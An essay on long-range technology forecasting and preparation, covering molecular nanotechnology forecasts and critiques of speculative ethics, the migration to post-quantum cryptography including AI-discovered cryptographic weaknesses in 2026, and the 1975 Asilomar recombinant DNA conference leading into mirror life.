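On 9 April 2003, before the letters, four witnesses testified to Congress about a bill to fund nanotechnology (transcript in House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Kurzweil told the committee that the "golden age" of nanotechnology was a couple of decades away. The table compares some of his expectations with what had happened by December 2026.

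| What Kurzweil expected | When | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most technology has key features measured in nanometres | 2020s | True of computer chips, but not of most manufactured goods |
| Factories turn software into almost any product for pennies a pound | 2020s | Nobody can do this |
| Three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably carbon nanotubes, become the main computing hardware | 2010s | Silicon chips still dominate |
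| Robots the size of blood cells diagnose and treat disease from inside the bloodstream | Feasible by about 2033 | No approved treatment uses them |

Not all of these forecasts have failed, since the 2020s have three years left and the deadline for nanobots is about seven years away. But the first did not follow even from Kurzweil's own trend. He told the committee that the parts of machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 every decade, or about 31 times in twenty years. By December he was giving the factor as about 4, or only 16 times in twenty years. At the faster rate, a part 3,000 nanometres across in 2003 would just reach 100 nanometres by 2023, but a one-millimetre gear would still be more than 300 times too big.

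The witnesses also disagreed about where the science stood. Kurzweil told the committee that there was now a consensus that assembly at this scale was feasible. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to prepare society for the technology, called it controversial and asked Congress for a feasibility review by unbiased physicists. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, testified that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines. Their testimony makes Kurzweil's claim of a consensus hard to believe, especially since Peterson was Drexler's closest ally.

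Peterson opposed Joy's proposal, arguing that delay might make the technology more dangerous because it would become easier to develop in secret. A project to build assemblers in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could easily watch it, but as tools improved, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were hard to monitor. She estimated that a focused project would take ten to fifteen years. No government funded one, so her forecast was never tested.

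### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler, but chemists have built many molecular machines, and three chemists, including Ben Feringa, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. In 2003 Kurzweil cited Feringa's light-powered 58-atom motor, among other examples, as evidence of progress towards assemblers. In 2013 a team in Manchester reported a machine that joins three amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but takes hours to form each bond. Microscopes with very fine tips can also move single atoms on a surface, as IBM researchers first showed in 1989.

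These results partly support both sides. The Manchester machine works in a liquid, much as Smalley thought precise chemistry must. The microscopes' solid tips can make and break chosen bonds in a vacuum, as Drexler proposed, but only very slowly and for a few kinds of atom. Smalley's list has grown but is still short, and neither man's view of what is ultimately possible has been proved or disproved.

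Meanwhile, less ambitious forms of nanotechnology have spread widely. Some of the most used Covid-19 vaccines, for instance, enter cells inside fatty particles about 100 nanometres across.

### If and then

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that ethicists had begun to treat the distant possibilities as though they had already arrived. His main target was the debate about enhancing human minds and bodies, but he applied the same criticism to molecular manufacturing. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a slide that goes roughly like this:

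1. Someone suggests a possible development: *if* molecular manufacturing became achievable within 20 to 50 years, it would bring global abundance.
2. They draw a consequence: *then* we would need a new way to organise our economies.
3. The "if" drops out. The consequence seems to require action now, so people begin to treat the development as certain.
4. Anyone who declines to prepare has to justify themselves, although nobody has shown that the development is likely.

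In one of Nordmann's examples, it is reasonable to ask whether withholding immortality would be murder if we could ever provide it. But the question can turn into an accusation that anyone who doubts today's anti-ageing research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann's second complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, and if philosophers, officials and the public devote it to incredible futures, they have less for developments that are already changing lives. He contrasts this with the response to global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life underwater.

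He also distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning it breaks no law of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning people can build it. Exploratory engineering can show at most that a design is physically possible. Building it may still require many intermediate tools that nobody knows how to make.

This describes a bad habit well, and Joy's route from molecular circuits to grey goo fits the description. But in one of Nordmann's own examples, the extrapolation he mocked turned out to be a better guide to speed than his doubts were. It came from the minutes of a workshop on brain implants that help paralysed people to communicate. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the minutes suggested that at this rate patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that the field was on any such curve, partly because nobody knew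 how to locate a thought in the brain. In 2023, two teams in California reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants read the signals for moving the mouth and tongue, so Nordmann was right to distinguish this from reading thoughts.

### The plea for less speculation

In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that ethics was lagging behind the science of nanotechnology. Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, argued in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009) that nanotechnology ethics had since overcorrected. By then, they pointed out, the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but much of this work concerned remote possibilities.

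As examples of neglect, they wrote that ethicists were discussing privacy in a world where machines could read thoughts, but few were examining deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities. Others worried about a flood of new diagnoses but paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

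Nordmann and Rip were answering the editors of a book on nanoethics, who thought that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. They objected that this view ignores what else the same people could have done with their time. They added that ethicists who discuss a promised technology make the promise more credible, and that this is why its most visionary promoters are often the first to call for ethical debate.

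Nordmann and Rip proposed two remedies. One was to examine the quality of promises, because few institutions held anyone to account for claims about nanotechnology. The other was to discuss particular technologies, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller semiconductors, instead of "nanotechnology" as a single revolution. Both seem sensible, and neither requires anyone to stop thinking about the distant future. A feasibility review of assemblers, which Drexler and Peterson both wanted, would have been the kind of check on promises that Nordmann and Rip recommended.

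### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had already answered Nordmann in 2008, arguing that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. The Collingridge dilemma supports this argument, since ethicists who wait until a technology is no longer speculative will be advising on something already hard to change.

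Roache also thought the argument about speculation missed the point. In her view, people should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, and a question doesn't deserve priority merely because it is current or likely to arise. A sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

Roache's principle is closer to Nordmann and Rip's position than it looks. Their appeal to opportunity cost is already a comparison of costs and benefits, and Roache could accept all their examples of neglected problems. The remaining dispute is over how to compare a well-understood problem with a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody knows. Roache's principle doesn't provide that probability, and Nordmann is suspicious of incredible futures partly because people have made up probabilities for them.

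*Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) later defended long horizons by arguing that Nordmann equates anticipation with knowing what will come, although people can also imagine several futures to examine their present assumptions and choices. On this view, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. That is true, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because an exercise that promises only reflection can always be said to have succeeded, unlike a forecast that gets a date wrong.

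In *Underrating the Mid-Range*, written for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Mike Treder (2008) suggests that people badly underrate the years between the near and the distant future. He thought they expect too much change within five years and do not fully grasp how extreme the changes over 50 to 100 years could be. He worried most about the period from five to twenty years ahead, when he expected dangers to grow faster than the ability to manage them. That period is about one to four technology generations ahead, at Kurzweil's figure of five to eight years per generation.

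Treder's range of five to twenty years, counted from 2008, runs from 2013 to 2028. He named pandemics among the problems of that period, and one came in 2020. He also wanted governments and companies to start by studying molecular manufacturing, which has not arrived, so his choice of horizon was better than his choice of first priority. The range is useful because many protections, such as new regulations, vaccine factories and treaties, take about that long to put in place.

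### Assemblers and the safety of nanoparticles

One objection to discussing assemblers was that it drew attention away from work on nanoparticles. Colvin thought that nanobots "distract us from the less exciting but more real issues". She told the House Committee on Science that sunscreens probably exposed people's skin to nanoscale particles, and that nobody knew whether this was a cause for concern. Kurzweil, who was looking ahead to the 2020s, was the witness at that hearing least worried about products already on sale. He called near-term nanotechnology relatively benign and thought existing safety rules sufficient, though under questioning he agreed that they needed some strengthening.

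There was very little money for safety. Colvin knew of $500,000 that the Environmental Protection Agency had set aside from its $5 million annual nanotechnology budget for research on environmental effects. The federal government was spending nearly $1 billion on nanotechnology, and she guessed that less than 1 per cent went to social, ethical and environmental studies. But the rest had not gone to assemblers. The national programme's list of technical challenges did not include self-replicating machines, and Peterson was still asking for a basic review.

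Colvin's explanation was that researchers and agencies justify their budgets by stressing exciting benefits, so nobody gains much from finding problems. Those incentives would have been the same without Drexler's writing. When the agency invited proposals on uses of nanotechnology, it received more than a hundred. Its call for work on environmental harm, which offered much smaller grants, drew only a handful.

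Alarm about assemblers may even have helped bring about the hearing. According to the committee's briefing paper, Joy's essay energised the debate and Crichton's novel revived it. Colvin opened her testimony with the novel, then asked for 5 per cent of the research budget to go to social, ethical and environmental studies. But the hearing might well have taken place without that alarm, since the National Academy of Sciences had already called for more research on the technology's social effects in 2002, and several speakers feared a repeat of the public backlash against genetically modified food.

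The displacement Nordmann feared is more plausible among ethicists, whose time was limited and whose subject was new. It can also happen to individuals, as it did to Joy when the prospect of abundance made present problems seem less pressing. But Nordmann and Rip counted publications on nanotechnology ethics, not what the writers would otherwise have worked on. Someone who enjoys writing about mind-reading machines would not necessarily have studied the toxicity of sunscreen instead.

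The nearer danger proved worth studying. In 2008, researchers in Britain reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos fibres. Five years earlier, Colvin had cited asbestos as an example of what happens when an industry grows before anyone checks its materials. Smalley, who had worked hard to calm fears about nanobots, was a leading researcher on nanotubes.

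### How much attention a small chance deserves

The insurance rule that Rees applies to climate change gives a rough estimate of how much it was worth spending in 2003 to prepare for assemblers. Suppose that runaway replicators would do $1 trillion of damage and that early preparation would prevent a tenth of it, or $100 billion. If the chance of this was one in a thousand, preparation was worth up to $100 million. If it was one in a million, preparation was worth up to $100,000, which might pay one researcher for a year. Nobody could say which probability was closer to the truth, and a higher estimate of the damage would raise both amounts.

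Whichever answer was right, nanobots deserved some attention, but less than the share of public discussion they received. Effort also has diminishing returns. The first careful study of how a replicator might escape could change how engineers design such machines, while the hundredth essay about grey goo probably adds nothing. The Foresight Institute had already drafted safety guidelines that prohibited unrestricted self-replication, especially in the natural environment. Designers could follow them with little effort, whether or not Smalley was right.

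The probability was so uncertain that research to narrow it down was worth funding. Congress ordered a feasibility study when it passed the nanotechnology bill in November 2003, although the law referred to molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a mechanical arm to guide them. The National Research Council committee that carried out the study also looked at Drexler's proposals. It reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing systems might work, and it favoured funding experiments to test the theory. The long-term question remained open, but governments could monitor the experimental results. If laboratories began to report dozens of reactions that a mechanical arm could carry out reliably, that would be strong evidence against Smalley's objection and would make the case for preparing much stronger.

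Whether that warning would come early enough depends on how long the protections take to prepare. Szilard had only ten weeks between the discovery of fission and the publication that made secrecy hopeless, because a single experiment supplied the missing fact. An assembler needs a long series of inventions, including the reactions, the arm, the controls and the means of copying itself, so outsiders would probably notice the early ones years before the last. Joy feared that self-replication might arrive suddenly. Nobody could rule that out, but in 2003 it was a reason to keep a few people watching the chemistry, for a small fraction of the funding Colvin wanted for work on the particles that people were already putting on their skin.

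## Quantum computers and the replacement of internet encryption

The danger from quantum computers was much better defined than the danger from molecular assemblers, since nobody in 2003 could establish whether assemblers were possible. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a large enough quantum computer would break the kinds of encryption that most internet traffic now depends on. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but governments and companies have been preparing for one for more than ten years.

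### What Shor proved

In the simplest kind of encryption, both sides use the same secret key. Two strangers on the internet don't yet share a key, and if one sends the other a key openly, an eavesdropper can copy it. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, solves this problem. Each person has two mathematically linked keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Browsers use similar mathematics to agree on a secret key with a bank's website. The private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Phones check such signatures before installing an update.

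All of this depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, the easy calculation is multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding those factors from 3,233 takes some searching. A typical RSA key contains a number 617 digits long. The fastest known method for factoring it on ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² steps, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). A billion computers each performing a billion steps a second would need about 160 million years. The other common family, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different hard problem and uses shorter keys.

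Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length of an RSA key makes it only about eight times harder to break. Longer keys therefore give no lasting protection. Encryption with a shared secret key is much less vulnerable, and a longer key is enough to protect it.

This feasibility claim had an unusually firm basis. Shor proved what the machine could do if it were built, whereas Drexler's calculations left open whether the chemistry would work. Shor's proof did not show whether or when anyone could build the machine.

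### The competition for new standards

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition to find replacements that would run on ordinary computers but resist attacks by quantum ones. Such encryption is called post-quantum cryptography. Experts were unsure when quantum computers would be able to break existing encryption. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had estimated in 2015 a one in seven chance that someone could break a 2,048-bit RSA key by 2026, and an even chance by 2031.

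The entries used several different kinds of mathematics, and cryptographers spent years trying to break them. In 2022, researchers broke two of the leading candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, using only ordinary computers. Like the planners of the genome project, NIST had avoided committing to one method before anyone knew which would work.

NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for signatures. The key-agreement standard and one signature standard rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The other signature standard uses older and better understood mathematics, but its signatures are much larger. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for key agreement.

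Organisations then have to replace the old encryption everywhere they use it. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines for American government agencies, and the White House budget office turned them into a schedule (Vought 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The law firm Skadden (2026) describes a parallel timetable for the defence department.

| Deadline | Civilian agencies | Defence department |
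|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | New key agreement in the most important systems | All systems support the new encryption, or leave service |
| End of 2031 | New signatures in the most important systems | All systems use it |
| 2035 | Remaining systems | – |

The work is slow partly because few organisations know where all their encryption is. The civilian schedule gives agencies until 2027 just to make inventories and plans. The new methods also take up more space. Slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026) show that a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of the new lattice standard takes 2,420. The difference is negligible for a laptop but can be a serious problem for a sensor on a slow radio link. Żarski and colleagues conclude that key agreement can move now with little overhead, and that signatures and slow links are the hard part.

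From the opening of the competition to the final deadline, the protection will have taken 19 years to put in place.

### Mosca's rule

Most protections only need to be ready before the danger arrives, but encryption has to be replaced earlier because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

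Mosca turned this into a simple rule. Suppose that data must stay secret for *x* years, that migration to new encryption takes *y* years, and that a code-breaking machine is *z* years away. The last data to use the old encryption will go out just before the migration ends, *y* years from now, and must stay secret until *x* + *y* years from now. If the machine arrives before then, someone can read that data while it is still sensitive. The organisation is therefore already late if

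*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose data must stay secret for ten years (*x* = 10), migration takes ten years (*y* = 10) and the quantum computer is 15 years away (*z* = 15). Because *x* + *y* exceeds *z* by five, the organisation is five years late, even though it will finish migrating five years before the machine arrives. Anything encrypted in the old way after year 5 will still be sensitive in year 15, and the old encryption stays in use until year 10. An eavesdropper can therefore collect five years of useful traffic. To prevent this, the organisation would have had to start five years ago or migrate in five years.

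Forging the signature on a 2026 software update would be of little use in 2041 if nobody still installed that update. For most signatures *x* is therefore close to zero, and with the same *y* and *z*, replacing them could wait another five years. This helps explain why the American deadlines put key agreement first.

To express the rule in technology generations, we need a length for each one. Quantum hardware has no agreed figure, so assume that a new generation arrives every three years. Suppose also that planners start the migration only when the code-breaking machine comes within their horizon. With the same values of *x*, *y* and *z*, this happens:

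| Generations they look ahead | Horizon | Migration starts | Migration ends | Old-style traffic exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | Year 12 | Year 22 | 17 years |
| 2 | 6 years | Year 9 | Year 19 | 14 years |
| 5 | 15 years | Now | Year 10 | 5 years |
| 7 | 21 years | 6 years ago | Year 4 | None |

In general, planning *n* generations ahead fails when *n* generations last less than *x* + *y*. If *x* + *y* is 20 years, looking two generations ahead fails whenever a generation lasts less than ten years, as it would by Kurzweil's figure of five to eight years.

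But the answer changes if planners count generations of encryption instead of quantum hardware. RSA has been in use for more than forty years, so looking one generation ahead would have been plenty. Counting generations is therefore a poor way to set a planning horizon when a threat and its target change at different speeds. Mosca's rule avoids this problem by using years.

Its result also depends on how long the data must stay secret. Vought's memo warns that a code-breaking machine may arrive in the coming decade, so *z* can be set at 10. An agency that protects its most important systems by the end of 2030 has a *y* of about 4.5. If its data must stay secret for five years, the sum is 9.5 and the agency is just in time. If the data must stay secret for 25 years, the sum is 29.5 and the agency is almost twenty years late. Setting a new deadline now cannot protect data that eavesdroppers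 have already recorded.

### Falling estimates of the machine needed

The hardest number to estimate is *z*, which depends on how fast quantum hardware improves and how large a machine is needed to break the encryption. Estimates of that size have fallen sharply.

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are unreliable. Researchers typically assume one error in every thousand operations, and breaking an RSA key takes billions of operations. The machine therefore has to spread each unit of information, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits so that it can detect and correct errors. A design for breaking RSA might need about 1,400 logical qubits but hundreds of thousands of physical ones.

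In 2012 the leading estimate was that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, lowered the estimate to 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered it to under a million on the same assumptions about hardware, although the calculation would take days instead of hours. The savings came from better algorithms and more compact error correction.

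Several teams published lower figures in 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues studied the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin (*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). *The Pinnacle Architecture* and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* returned to RSA but assumed different hardware.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
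| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Similar |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | RSA | About 100,000 | Nearly a month | Many long-range links between qubits |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits designed to suppress one type of error |

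Between 2012 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA encryption halved about every 15 months on comparable hardware assumptions. Extending this trend would be risky because Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware. The much lower estimates since then assume different hardware.

The decline still shows how a forecast based on hardware alone can go wrong. Suppose that the best machine has 1,000 usable qubits and that the number doubles every two years. Reaching Gidney and Ekerå's 20 million would take about 29 years, but reaching the 900,000 in Gidney's later design would take only about 20. One paper would have brought the date forward by nine years without any change in the hardware. A planner who had ample time under Mosca's rule before that paper appeared could have been late once it did.

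Google's researchers, including Babbush and Gidney, have begun to treat these improvements as sensitive. For the elliptic-curve estimate, they withheld their designs and published a mathematical proof that the designs existed, which let others check the numbers without learning the details. According to Żarski and colleagues, another group openly published a design for the main step that needed comparable resources about three months later. Szilard's secrecy campaign met much the same problem in 1939.

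### The sceptics' case

Existing machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, most of them too error-prone for this work. Even Gidney's 2025 design would need several hundred times as many. Babbush and colleagues are wary of the lowest figures. They point out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others in a layout nobody has demonstrated, and they think a simpler machine with half a million qubits is probably easier to build.

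Some scientists doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that engineers could never control the astronomical number of continuous quantities that describe the state of a thousand qubits. The mathematician Gil Kalai expects error correction to fail at scale. Google weakened Kalai's argument in 2024 by showing that a logical qubit became more reliable when it was spread over more physical qubits, as the theory predicts. But Google tested only a single logical qubit, and the machine would need 1,400 reliable ones working together for days.

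The factoring record looks even less impressive. IBM researchers used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, and experimenters made little real progress beyond that for decades. Many of the record numbers were chosen to be easy to factor, and in 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the field by matching its published records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. Their criticism is fair, but the records are a poor guide to *z*, because progress on factoring should stay small until error correction works at scale and could then be fast.

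In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating federal civilian systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. By the insurance rule that Rees uses for climate change, a 10 per cent chance of a code-breaking machine in time to matter would justify that spending if migration prevented more than $71 billion in losses. Losses that large seem plausible for a government whose tax, benefit and health systems all depend on encryption, though nobody can calculate them with any confidence.

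A sceptic could add that the new algorithms are less tested than the old ones, so a hasty switch might reduce security. A good answer is to use a hybrid system, in which an attacker has to break both the old and the new encryption to read a message. Bernstein (2024), in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, asked NIST to phase out the use of elliptic curves alone much faster, but to make clear that hybrids could continue.

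None of this requires confidence that the machine is coming soon. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports ending the use of vulnerable encryption between 2030 and 2035 because, in his words, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". The sceptics may well be right about the date. Mosca gave the machine a one in seven chance of arriving by 2026, and it almost certainly has not, but a planner who accepted his estimate already saw a six in seven chance of that outcome.

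### The December 2026 findings

The first serious alarm about encryption in use came from AI. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

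The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the encryption has. The companies did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected, and that the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies had planned to finish their own migration several years from now but have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

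Others have tried to guess which systems are affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Prince also suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, urged calm and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency.

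Secrecy makes Mosca's rule hard to apply here. If someone turns a weakness into a practical attack, *z* could be very small, and *z* may already be zero for anyone who found the weakness earlier and kept quiet. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them, but outsiders can't establish this. He also warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

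### Why the preparation helped anyway

The planners of the new post-quantum standards expected the danger to come from quantum computers. The first alarm came from elsewhere, as Dertouzos might have predicted, but the standards were still useful. They replace the mathematics that the old systems rely on, so they protect against anyone who learns to exploit that mathematics, with or without a quantum computer. If governments had prepared only by restricting sales of quantum hardware or monitoring the laboratories that build it, their work would not have helped in December 2026.

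The early start also mattered. If NIST had waited until June 2026, when the White House budget office judged that a machine might come within a decade, the same pace would have produced the first standards in 2034 and completed the migration in 2045. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had no finished standard in December 2026. They could have adopted untested designs, but Rainbow and SIKE had looked sound for years before researchers broke them. Instead, ten years of other people's work had greatly reduced *y* for both companies. Much of the internet's standard software already supported the new methods, and they could plan to switch in months.

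NIST's planners also had some luck, because nothing guaranteed that the weaknesses AI found would be in the old mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. On 30 November, Anthropic published further work on lattices. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. Anthropic, however, said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the type of lattice that the main new standards use.

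This makes it important to be able to change encryption again. Vought's memo tells agencies to build systems that let administrators replace an algorithm by changing a setting instead of rewriting the software. Engineers call this cryptographic agility, and it closely follows Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct. But agility helps only if there is another tested algorithm to change to. NIST has already published a signature standard that does not depend on lattices. For key agreement, where eavesdroppers can collect data in advance, its only finished standard in September 2026 was the lattice-based one, and the HQC standard was still pending.

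## Genetic engineering in 1975 and mirror bacteria since 2024

Biologists have twice tried to limit their own research before it hurt anyone, and they looked much further ahead the second time. At Asilomar in California in 1975, they dealt with genetic engineering experiments that laboratories could do within months. Since December 2024, a group of scientists has been trying to stop anyone from ever making mirror bacteria, which probably no one will be able to do for at least another decade.

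### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it every time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Then in 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a much easier way to move genes between organisms, so more scientists could do such experiments and Berg's caution alone was no longer enough.

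In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. These would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or inserted genes from animal viruses. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo calls the scientists' response remarkably swift, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide how the work could resume. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they would discuss only how to keep the new organisms from harming laboratory staff and the public. They would not discuss biological weapons or the alteration of human genes.

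### Four levels of containment

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' published conclusions, matched precautions to the estimated risk. Physical barriers would keep organisms inside the laboratory. Researchers would also use biological barriers to limit the harm from any escape: weakened bacteria that could hardly survive elsewhere, and carriers (the pieces of DNA that take a gene into a cell) that could not easily spread to other hosts.

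| Estimated risk | Physical precautions, each level adding to the last | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
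| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste | Rigorously tested and unable to grow elsewhere |

A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the meeting. For one class of weakened bacteria, the guidelines required that no more than one cell in 100 million preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion cells, so a spill of that size might still leave ten cells carrying the DNA. The barriers made an accident much less likely to spread, but nobody claimed they made this impossible.

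Berg and colleagues had recommended starting with strict precautions and changing them as biologists learned more. This probably helped the sceptics accept the rules, since they expected the evidence to show that the danger was small. Experiments did show this. In one, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. NIH began to relax its rules substantially in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or assigned them to the lowest containment level.

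The guidelines hampered some research while they were strict. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-containment laboratory in England, and later found that it had accidentally copied the rat gene. Its Californian rival, Genentech, built the gene chemically, which the guidelines barely restricted, and made human insulin in bacteria that year. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole episode as a mistake. But patients were using Genentech's insulin by 1982, so the rules can't have delayed the field by much.

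### Weapons and human genes

The organisers had good reasons to exclude the larger questions. They had three and a half days, and researchers would not hold off their experiments indefinitely. The participants argued until the last night even about laboratory safety, after lawyers had warned them that they could be liable for accidents. Biologists could also carry out laboratory rules themselves, but they did not control governments' weapons programmes and had no special authority to decide which human genes people should be allowed to change.

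Other institutions already seemed to be dealing with weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, but it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union had already set up Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of its secret programme. Soviet scientists later engineered plague and anthrax bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the kinds of experiment that Berg's letter had asked everyone to postpone. This was the worst result of the meeting's omissions, though it is hard to see what a session on weapons could have done about it. Several Soviet scientists attended, but they could not have spoken freely. At best, Western biologists might have pressed their governments harder for inspections.

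Human gene therapy turned out better. A US presidential commission examined it in 1982, NIH set up a review process, and the first approved trial began in 1990. The question could wait in 1975 because the preparation took less than ten years and the first trial was fifteen years away.

Heritable changes to human genes were further off. An international summit that Baltimore chaired in 2015 called it irresponsible to make such changes before there was broad agreement and better evidence of safety. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He knew of the warning and went ahead anyway, so a similar warning in 1975 would probably not have stopped him.

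A more damaging criticism concerns who took part. Scholars of science policy such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have argued that by reducing the subject to laboratory safety, the organisers left it to biologists to settle. Other people did not always accept that. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while residents studied the issue. When engineered crops reached Europe in the 1990s, many objections concerned labelling and corporate control of farming, which airlocks and weakened bacteria could not address. Berg and colleagues had acknowledged that uses in industry and agriculture might raise serious problems later, but the meeting produced no plan for them. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the meeting's wider implications remain controversial.

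In February 2025 about 300 people returned to the same conference centre for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. This time the organisers put weapons on the agenda, along with AI and organisms intended for release into the environment, evidently because they thought the topics excluded in 1975 belonged with laboratory safety. But the meeting produced separate appeals rather than a common set of rules that laboratories could apply right away. That gives some support to the narrow scope of 1975, though the 2025 participants also had no suspended experiments waiting for an answer. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes one of the appeals, which was that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

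### Molecular handedness

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Both forms have the same atoms connected in the same way, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars.

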